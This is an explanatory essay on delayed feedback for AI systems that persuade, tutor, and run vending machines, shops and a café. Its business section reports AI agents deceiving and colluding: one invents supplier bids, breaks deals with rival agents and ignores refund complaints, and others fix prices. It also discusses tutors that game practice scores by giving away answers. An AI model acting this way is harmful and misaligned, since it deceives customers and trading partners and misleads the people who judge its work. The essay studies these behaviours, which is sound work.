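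Talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Some of that difference may be because the conversations contained more text. The results are a weak guide to tasks where the other person does not lack information. For example, an employee who resents a new manager may already know all the facts.

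### From opinions to actions

Training a model to change opinions may not make it better at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), many of the same researchers analysed 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Providing information changed attitudes, but they found no evidence that it changed behaviour.

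Opinion change is therefore a poor proxy outcome for action. A proxy outcome is an early, easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. A campaign that wants signatures or donations could not rely on a reward model trained only on opinion change, and would have to collect new data from people on whether they sign or donate.

With different instructions, AI raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of the four experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a single donation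 achieves, again because this had worked in an earlier experiment with people.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

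This makes lasting persuasion much harder to learn than immediate persuasion. A developer might want to test whether a new version of a model is a tenth more persuasive. If opinions again have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a tenth of the immediate effect, or 1.3 points, takes about 6,000 conversations per version. A tenth of the lasting effect is only 0.19 points, so detecting it takes about 277,000 conversations per version, followed by a wait of most of a year. The developer could instead train on immediate effects and hope that they predict lasting ones. AI did keep at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders, so its advantage was not purely momentary.

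### Persuading the same person again

A persuader who deals with the same person repeatedly also has to keep that person's trust. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they got quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

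People followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 per cent. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success did not change. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders, and its success declined similarly.

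Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument made almost no difference to how often they followed that person later. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers learned to discount what the models said. They also found that the models repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than people did, which may have made the models' tactics easier to recognise. However, they used another language model to count those patterns.

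A system that learns only from single conversations gets no penalty for losing a listener's trust, because the loss shows up in later conversations. To learn from that loss, the system would need rewards that cover a series of conversations with the same person, which would take little time in a quiz but months with a customer. However, the system may not need to learn this from experience. Claude's success did not fall significantly when it argued for correct answers, so a rule against arguing for false ones might prevent most of the damage.

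### A prediction about trained persuaders

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". They argued that chance limits how well anyone can persuade and that people are already close to that limit. They also thought that people's slowness doesn't matter in most areas.

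*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, says that evidence is already proving the prediction wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. The experiment does not settle the matter, because people give up nothing when they change their opinion in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to earlier tests. They had also noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, so they could dismiss the £1 donations too.

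The quiz comes closer to meeting their condition, because agreeing with a wrong answer cost people money. Claude got people to agree with wrong answers 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for human persuaders. But the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their own interests, and the human persuaders were participants with no special training. In the donation experiment, people knew what giving would cost them and the AI was compared with professionals, but donating at most £1 to charity barely goes against a person's self-interest.

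The prediction as worded therefore remains untested, but the evidence counts against the reasoning behind it. If people were close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have changed opinions so much more than elite debaters did. Its advantage came mainly from its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, and they could count slow typing as another. But a campaign choosing between a person and an AI has no reason to make that allowance.

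### Paid strangers and typed messages

All the listeners in these experiments were paid volunteers, and the people trying to persuade them were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage held in almost every subgroup they examined, but people who would never volunteer for such a study may respond differently. Messages between friends can be unusually effective, and a patient may trust a doctor more than a stranger who cites 37 facts. The researchers also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

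Typing may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared answers, as a campaign worker could, or use their voice or face. It is unclear how much being seen and heard would have helped. Other researchers have found that political messages on video are only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and that skilled listening added nothing to persuasion in video calls. Neither finding covers a courtroom or a sales meeting, where people may judge the speaker as much as the argument.

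Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone to listen. AISI says it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI without being recruited for a survey. Getting strangers to start talking and keep talking is a large part of a canvasser's job, but in these experiments the researchers did it for both the AI and the human persuaders.

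## Teaching, where results come late

Researchers can measure a change of opinion as soon as a conversation ends, but a teacher's success depends on what a pupil can do without help weeks or years later. Anyone training an AI tutor therefore needs earlier measures of success, such as practice scores, ratings or a quiz at the end of the lesson. How much the delay matters depends on how well these measures predict the later results.

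### Better grades now, worse grades later

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to instructors in introductory courses and the compulsory courses that follow. All students in a course follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams. Even humanities majors have to take a second calculus course and six engineering courses, so a bad calculus instructor cannot cause weak students to drop out of the data.

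Students whose instructors did most to raise grades in the first mathematics course did worse, on average, in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of experienced and highly qualified instructors tended to get lower grades in those instructors' courses but higher grades afterwards. Students' ratings of their instructors predicted grades in the current course but were poor predictors of grades in later ones.

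Instructors see the exam in advance, so they can spend class time raising scores instead of building lasting knowledge. Students who found the first course easy may also have worked less in the next. The negative link was weak, so an academy that promoted instructors on current grades would probably do only slight harm. An AI system trained to raise those grades could do more harm, because it would try far more methods than any instructor does.

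### Practice with a chatbot

The Air Force students sat their exams alone, but an AI tutor can distort practice scores more directly by doing the work for pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils practised and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

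Some classes practised with their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a guarded tutor based on the same model. The tutor's instructions were to give hints instead of answers, and they included correct solutions and common mistakes that teachers had written down for each problem. For each chatbot, the table shows the average score of the classes without one plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

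| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not measurably change exam scores. A developer judging by practice scores would have correctly preferred the guarded tutor to the plain chatbot, but would have wrongly concluded that both taught more than a textbook.

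Pupils most often asked the plain chatbot for the answer. When they did, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. But its errors explained little of the fall in exam scores, and the researchers think scores fell mainly because pupils had let it do their thinking. Yet pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

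*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three other experiments with a similar result. AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but they then did worse and gave up sooner on tasks without it.

The Turkish exam came at the end of the same session, so the researchers discovered the harm in 90 minutes, just by taking the chatbot away. Such a test cannot show how much the pupils will remember, and finding that out takes longer.

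### When the trials tested their pupils

Most trials of AI tutors have tested people on the day of the lesson. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 students on a Harvard physics course took one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems together. Their scores on tests straight after the lessons rose about twice as much with the AI tutor.

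*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. The 2,383 participants took part of a practice GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, before and after an hour of either tutoring or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. On average, the 13 AI tutors came within 0.6 points of the human tutors. The researchers could establish equivalence for mathematics and for both parts of the exam combined, but not for the verbal part alone. No group practised without a tutor, so some of the gain may have come from the practice problems.

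In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that suggests replies to human tutors. They gave it to about half of 783 online mathematics tutors, who taught 1,013 American primary and middle-school pupils over seven weeks. Pupils passed the short test for a lesson in 66 per cent of sessions when their tutor had the system and 62 per cent otherwise. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the figures were 65 and 56 per cent. The researchers found no significant gain in end-of-year tests, but pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the system, so the trial had little chance of detecting one.

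Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested how help with one topic affected pupils' performance on the next. The trial covered 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which a human tutor checked messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. They then got the first question on the next topic right 56.2 per cent of the time after a hint, 60.7 per cent after a chat with a human tutor and 66.2 per cent after a chat with LearnLM. The AI's lead over human tutors was uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

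Two trials in 2026 tested people about a week after they studied. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Both the later gain and the drop between tests could be due to chance.

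Students who had AI write their essays submitted much better work than students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This is weak evidence about the effect of having AI write essays, because probably fewer than ten students did so, and they had chosen to.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues had over 6,000 pupils in Tennessee practise mathematics for one class period. Half had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Among pupils without an AI tutor, this rule raised the share who managed three in a row by 28.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on their scores a week later. A streak can also come from persistence or lucky guesses. Under the same rule, an AI tutor raised scores on the first practised topic by about 3 points, which was only marginally significant.

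Longer trials come closer to measuring what a school wants, but the AI may change before they end. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where some teachers used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their classes ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead, though the true gain could have been anywhere from close to zero to almost half a standard deviation. Google replaced the model with a newer version for the last three weeks, so the result can't be attributed to either version alone.

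*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools. Pupils in the chosen year groups practised on the website Khan Academy, with access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Earlier research suggests the website would have produced similar gains without the tutor, which pupils rarely used. The median pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

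Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which many pupils never logged on, so the researchers could not tell whether the tutor worked. A company with a million registered pupils may therefore have far fewer tutoring sessions to learn from than that number suggests.

### How developers train tutors

Developers can train an AI tutor on experts' opinions without waiting for pupils' results. Experts either choose the better of two replies or score each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the tutor asks the pupil to explain a step. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which then guides the tutor's training. Google used experts' preferences this way to train LearnLM.

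Silver and Sutton call such ratings prejudgement. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. Some models that did badly in these comparisons still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors. One reason may be reply speed, which an expert cannot judge from a lesson plan. In mathematics, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages, solved more practice problems and learned more.

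Developers can also use simulated pupils. In 2025, David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor by reinforcement learning without any human ratings. The tutor discussed a mathematics problem with another language model playing the pupil, which then attempted the problem several times. The reward was

reward = solve rate + (approval − 1) × λ

The solve rate is the share of the pupil's attempts that are correct. Approval is 1 if other models judge that the tutor was helpful and did not give the answer away, and 0 otherwise. λ is the penalty for failing that check. With λ = 0.75, a tutor that reveals the answer and gets a solve rate of 0.9 scores 0.15, while one that gives acceptable hints with a solve rate of 0.5 scores 0.5. Without the penalty, training would favour telling the pupil the answer, which is what went wrong with the plain chatbot in Turkey.

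The trained tutor did about as well as LearnLM on the researchers' tests, which also used simulated pupils. Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues trained another tutor to prefer replies that a separate model predicted would lead the pupil to answer correctly on the next turn. Both methods reward success within the conversation or immediately after it.

### Whether a simulated pupil can be ignorant and then learn

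A language model that can compare decimals can imitate a student who can't, but it may start answering correctly after the slightest hint or make mistakes that no child would. A weaker model fails some problems without imitating anyone, but often for different reasons than a child would. Many children think 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4, and a tutor has to uncover that belief. A small model might get the same question wrong through a slip and correct it when told to check its work.

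Developers can write a known misconception into the simulated pupil's instructions, much as therapists wrote rules for the clients in CARE, or they can train the model on real lessons. Scarlatos and others compared these approaches in 2026 using recorded conversations from real mathematics tutoring. Models that relied on instructions alone imitated pupils poorly. Further training on the conversations made them much better, but they were still limited.

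It is harder to simulate a pupil learning something than a pupil who doesn't know it. Dinucu-Jianu's simulated pupil attempts the problem with the whole conversation still in its input, like a child taking a test with the lesson notes open. The model has not changed, so without the conversation it would do only as well as before. Its score can show that an explanation is usable, but not that anyone would remember it next week.

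Older tutoring programs contain a simple model of a pupil who does learn. In knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1995, the program keeps an estimate p of the probability that the pupil has mastered a skill. After a correct answer it updates the estimate to

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

where s is the chance of a slip by a pupil who has the skill, and g is the chance of a lucky guess by one who does not. It then allows for a chance t that the pupil learned the skill from the exercise:

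new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Suppose the estimated probability that a pupil knows a skill (p) is 0.4, the chance of a slip (s) is 0.1, the chance of a lucky guess (g) is 0.2, and the chance of learning the skill at each step (t) is 0.1. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.775. Developers estimate these numbers from the records of real pupils. The model helps a program decide when a pupil is ready to move on, but it uses the same t however good the explanation was. To find out how t depends on the explanation, someone has to try different explanations on people.

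Simulated pupils also tend to keep answering, whereas most of Khanmigo's pupils ignored it most of the time. In the Eedi trial, human tutors edited LearnLM's messages most often because of its pace, as it kept asking thoughtful questions after pupils had found the answer and wanted to leave. A tutor that practises only on pupils who never lose patience gets no feedback on its pace.

### Predicting the late result from several early ones

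In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to use early results without relying on any single one. They call it a surrogate index. For a tutor, it would work like this:

1. Take the records of earlier pupils, including several early results, S, and the late result, Y. Use them to fit h(S), the average late result for pupils with those early results.
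2. Give some new pupils the tutor at random and measure their early results.
3. Estimate the tutor's late effect as the average of h(S) for pupils with the tutor minus the average of h(S) for pupils without it.

The estimate is correct only if the early results capture the tutor's whole effect on late results, so that two pupils with the same early results have the same expected late result whether or not they had the tutor. The relation between early and late results must also be the same for the new pupils as for the old ones. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme and found that employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

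Suppose tutor A raises practice scores by 20 points but lowers final exam scores by 3, while tutor B raises practice scores by 10 points and exam scores by 4. A developer who chooses by practice score will pick A, and the pupils will score 7 points lower in the exam than they would have with B. Using practice scores to predict exam scores does not help. If each extra practice point was associated with 0.3 extra exam points in the old records, the developer would predict an exam gain of 6 points for A and 3 for B, and would still pick A.

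Now suppose the developer also gives an unaided quiz the next day, and the old records yield this index:

predicted change in exam score = 0.1 × change in practice score + 0.5 × change in quiz score

| Tutor | Practice | Quiz | Exam, predicted from practice | Exam, predicted from both | Exam, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | −10 | +6 | −3 | −3 |
| B | +10 | +6 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| C | +10 | +16 | +3 | +9 | +1 |

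The index correctly ranks B above A, but it wrongly ranks tutor C first. C has drilled its pupils in the kinds of question that appear in the quiz, so their scores no longer mean what they did in the old records. A developer who trains a tutor to raise the index could therefore end up with one like C instead of one like B.

The same assumption failed with the plain chatbot in Turkey. In ordinary classes, practice scores predict exam scores because a pupil who solves many practice problems usually understands the topic, but they stop predicting exam scores once a chatbot supplies the answers.

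### Which early results researchers have checked

An early result can predict which pupils will do well without predicting which teaching works. Wang and colleagues found that pupils scored 0.02 standard deviations higher on a later standardised test for each additional end-of-lesson test they had completed. From this, they estimated that a full year with their system might add 0.024 standard deviations. But able pupils complete more of these tests and would score higher anyway, so the link does not show that helping a pupil complete one more test would raise their later score.

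The best evidence that an early result reflects good teaching comes from yearly school tests. In 2014, Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff used the records of 2.5 million American children to show that pupils whose teachers raised test scores most were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. They checked this by tracking what happened when teachers changed schools. Their finding contrasts with Carrell and West's, perhaps because yearly tests cover more material than a single course exam or leave less room for teaching tailored to the test.

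Test scores still miss much of a teacher's long-term effect on pupils. Kirabo Jackson found in 2018 that American teachers' effects on attendance, behaviour and grades were better predictors of whether pupils finished high school than their effects on test scores. This supports combining several early results, as the surrogate index does, but nobody has shown that an index based on human teachers works for an AI tutor that teaches differently.

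Other common measures of learning have proved unreliable: aided practice scores in Turkey, streaks of correct answers in Tennessee, and pupils' own opinions at the Air Force Academy and in Turkey. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students with AI learned more but did not rate their knowledge any higher. An unaided test on the same day is much better, since it revealed the harm from the plain chatbot. None of the trials described here checked whether the AI tutor with the best same-day results also had the best results a year later.

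### How much delay limits AI tutors

Having more pupils lets a developer learn more from each exam, even though it doesn't bring the exam forward. By the formula used earlier for comparing two policies, detecting a gain of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 pupils with each version of a tutor. A developer can also test ten features at once, such as how soon the tutor gives a hint, by switching each one on or off at random for each pupil. Each feature then splits the same pupils in half, so 12,800 pupils are enough to test all ten, provided the features work independently. A developer with a million active pupils could test far smaller effects, or combinations of features, in a single year.

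That year would be only one round of learning, and some pupils would drop out before the end. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for British science exams, lost 30.7 per cent of its pupils between the first test and the last. It lost more from the group without the tutor, so the tutor's apparent benefit of 0.33 standard deviations may partly reflect which pupils stayed.

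Northcutt and colleagues defend testing only on the day of the lesson on the grounds that AI tutors can become outdated before a retention study is ready to publish. This is a good reason not to wait a year to judge one model. But a finding about how to teach, like one about how to persuade, can stay useful after the model tested is outdated, because developers can write it into a later model's instructions.

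AI tutors also start with decades of psychological research on what pupils remember after days or months, which language models learn about from text. Psychologists have found, for example, that pupils remember material longer when they spread out their practice and recall it from memory. The models in StudentBench needed only two fairly simple prompts to match human tutors' same-day results, so reaching that level did not require years of feedback from their own pupils. Human teachers wait just as long to see lasting results, and they still improve in their first few years.

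Delay matters more when a developer wants a tutor to produce more lasting knowledge than any known method does. If pupils took an unaided test one week after each lesson, the developer could make at most about 50 rounds of improvement a year, and yearly exams could show whether the one-week test was still a good guide. A developer who cares about what pupils can do in a job ten years later has no comparable check, because by the time those results arrive, the tutor will have gone through hundreds of rounds of training on early results that may no longer predict them.

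## Sales, management and running a business

A shopkeeper learns whether a price works much sooner than a teacher learns whether a lesson did, because customers either buy or walk away. It takes longer to learn whether the shop makes money, since that also depends on suppliers, staff and rent. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has had them run small businesses in simulation and in the real world. Its experiments allow a rough comparison of how similar agents do with simulated and real people.

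### A vending machine in simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. It looks up real wholesalers with a search engine and emails them, but the wholesalers never receive the emails. GPT-4o writes the replies, using information from the web about what each wholesaler sells.

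A formula simulates the customers, who never ask for a discount. For each product, GPT-4o sets a usual price, the normal daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of −2, charging 10 per cent more than usual cuts sales by 20 per cent. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer, and adds random noise.

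The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and finished with $844. But Claude sold nothing in its worst run. It treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee kept coming out of its account.

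Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000, according to Futurism. In a competitive version, where several agents run rival machines, Claude Opus 5 set a record in the summer of 2026 with an average of $11,182. Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that its opponents were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

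Opus 5's methods would be risky in a real business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents, and ignored complaints when it should have paid refunds. A real customer whose complaint is ignored can dispute the charge or warn colleagues. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less and showed none of the deception Andon Labs had found in earlier models, although it still fixed prices to some extent. Comparing two models isn't enough to show that honesty caused the lower score. But an agent trained on this score would learn to lie whenever the simulated suppliers and customers punished lying less than real ones do.

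Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, based a larger simulation on six months of sales from 99 real vending machines. An agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and paying 35 yuan for each visit to restock a machine. The researchers fitted the simulated demand to earlier sales records and compared it with eight later weeks of real sales. The totals matched to within 0.7 per cent. However, the researchers did not test their assumption about how customers respond to prices, which is that raising a product's price by 10 per cent typically makes it about a quarter less attractive. An agent that learned pricing in this simulation would be learning to price for customers who behave as the researchers assumed.

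Shi and colleagues compared five language models with a fixed set of rules for managing stock. The rules build on a formula from 1951 for a seller who has to order before knowing demand. If a missed sale costs the seller a profit of u, and an unsold item costs o, the best quantity to stock is the q for which

probability that demand is at most q = u / (u + o)

A seller who makes 3 yuan on each item sold and loses 1 yuan on each item left unsold should stock enough to meet demand three times out of four. Following the rules produced a final total of 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

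The agents had half a year of feedback and made little use of it. All five models' assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, though changes in demand and stock may explain some of the slowdown. GLM-5.3-Flash tried four times to send out four units of a product when only three were left. It corrected the mistake, then made the same one five days later. AutoVend has no customers or suppliers to talk to, so none of these losses came from a lack of social skill.

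### A fridge in an office

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could message it on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge, and Claudius was not told that they also played the wholesalers.

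The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it charged $3 for Coke Zero when staff could get it free from a nearby fridge. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then asked for them too. Claudius sold the cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. One pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also once promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

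In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many changes together and the employees were growing tired of asking for discounts.

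Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to press Claudius to make a profit, but this did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. On some nights they drifted from discussing business to congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Anthropic stopped most of this with firmer instructions.

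Customers could still get Claudius into trouble. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this and, after another suggestion, announced that an employee had become the actual chief executive.

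Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had even more success. Their newsroom's agent started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far". The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed most of these problems, because it simulated customers with a formula, and those customers could not, for example, lie about a vote. But developers can add what they learn from real customers to a simulator. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 builds on lessons from real deployments, and any number of agents can now practise against its difficult suppliers without waiting for real people.

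Newer models also seem harder to trick. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

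### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of human employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, up to $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on the opening day.

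The stock was odd as well. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes a *New York Times* description of a shop with empty front windows, no signs outside, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the shop was still losing money in September, though its employees were content. They may have been content because the AI supervisor was "a damn near non-entity", as one of them told Pirate Wires for *The First Human Fired by AI*.

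That August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring the worker. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, even though the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late while alone on duty.

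People had a large part in the dismissal. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training over several months without going further. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* repeats the company's statement that it intervenes only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Andon Labs wasn't responding to such a decision when it reminded Luna of the attendance policy, so Luna had more help than that rule implies.

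Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs since April 2026. It advertised for staff, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and offered them jobs. It also obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Daily operations went less well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and too late on others, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that it also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and told a barista to expect a nonexistent event for 150 people.

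By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, much of that on setting up. Half a year later it was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Labs designs the simulations, runs the businesses and supplies most of the facts about them. It also has something to sell. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform. The company gets publicity whether its businesses succeed or fail spectacularly. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* in June that people probably couldn't do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine, but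 that is hard to reconcile with the company's own estimate of what a person could earn in the simulation. There is only one shop and one café, and nobody has opened identical ones with human managers to compare them with. Small shops often lose money, and SFist reports that the founders never expected this shop to do well.

### What went wrong, and what practice would mend

The failures have different causes, and live practice with people would help with only some of them.

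| Failure | Most likely cause | Would practice with real people help? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius gives discounts and free goods to people who ask | Excessive helpfulness | Yes, but instructions and cost checks also help |
| Claudius believes a false claim about a vote | Poor social judgment | Yes, if some of the people try to deceive it |
| Luna overlooks 11 late arrivals | Memory, and perhaps excessive helpfulness | Only with the helpfulness |
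| Luna schedules nobody for the opening day | Memory or planning | No |
| Mona orders 3,000 gloves | Memory, or failure to check the stock | No |
| Claudius sells Coke next to free Coke | Poor business idea | No, sales figures are enough |
| Luna fills an unmarked shop with candles | Poor business idea | Yes, but slowly, through what customers buy |

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to please. If so, user ratings may have contributed to the problem, and more practice with people who reward generosity would make it worse. An AI shopkeeper has to be rewarded for profit while it learns from customers who gain from its mistakes. Anthropic suggested in its first account that reinforcement learning on business decisions could provide this training, but it had not trained a model specifically for the job in either phase.

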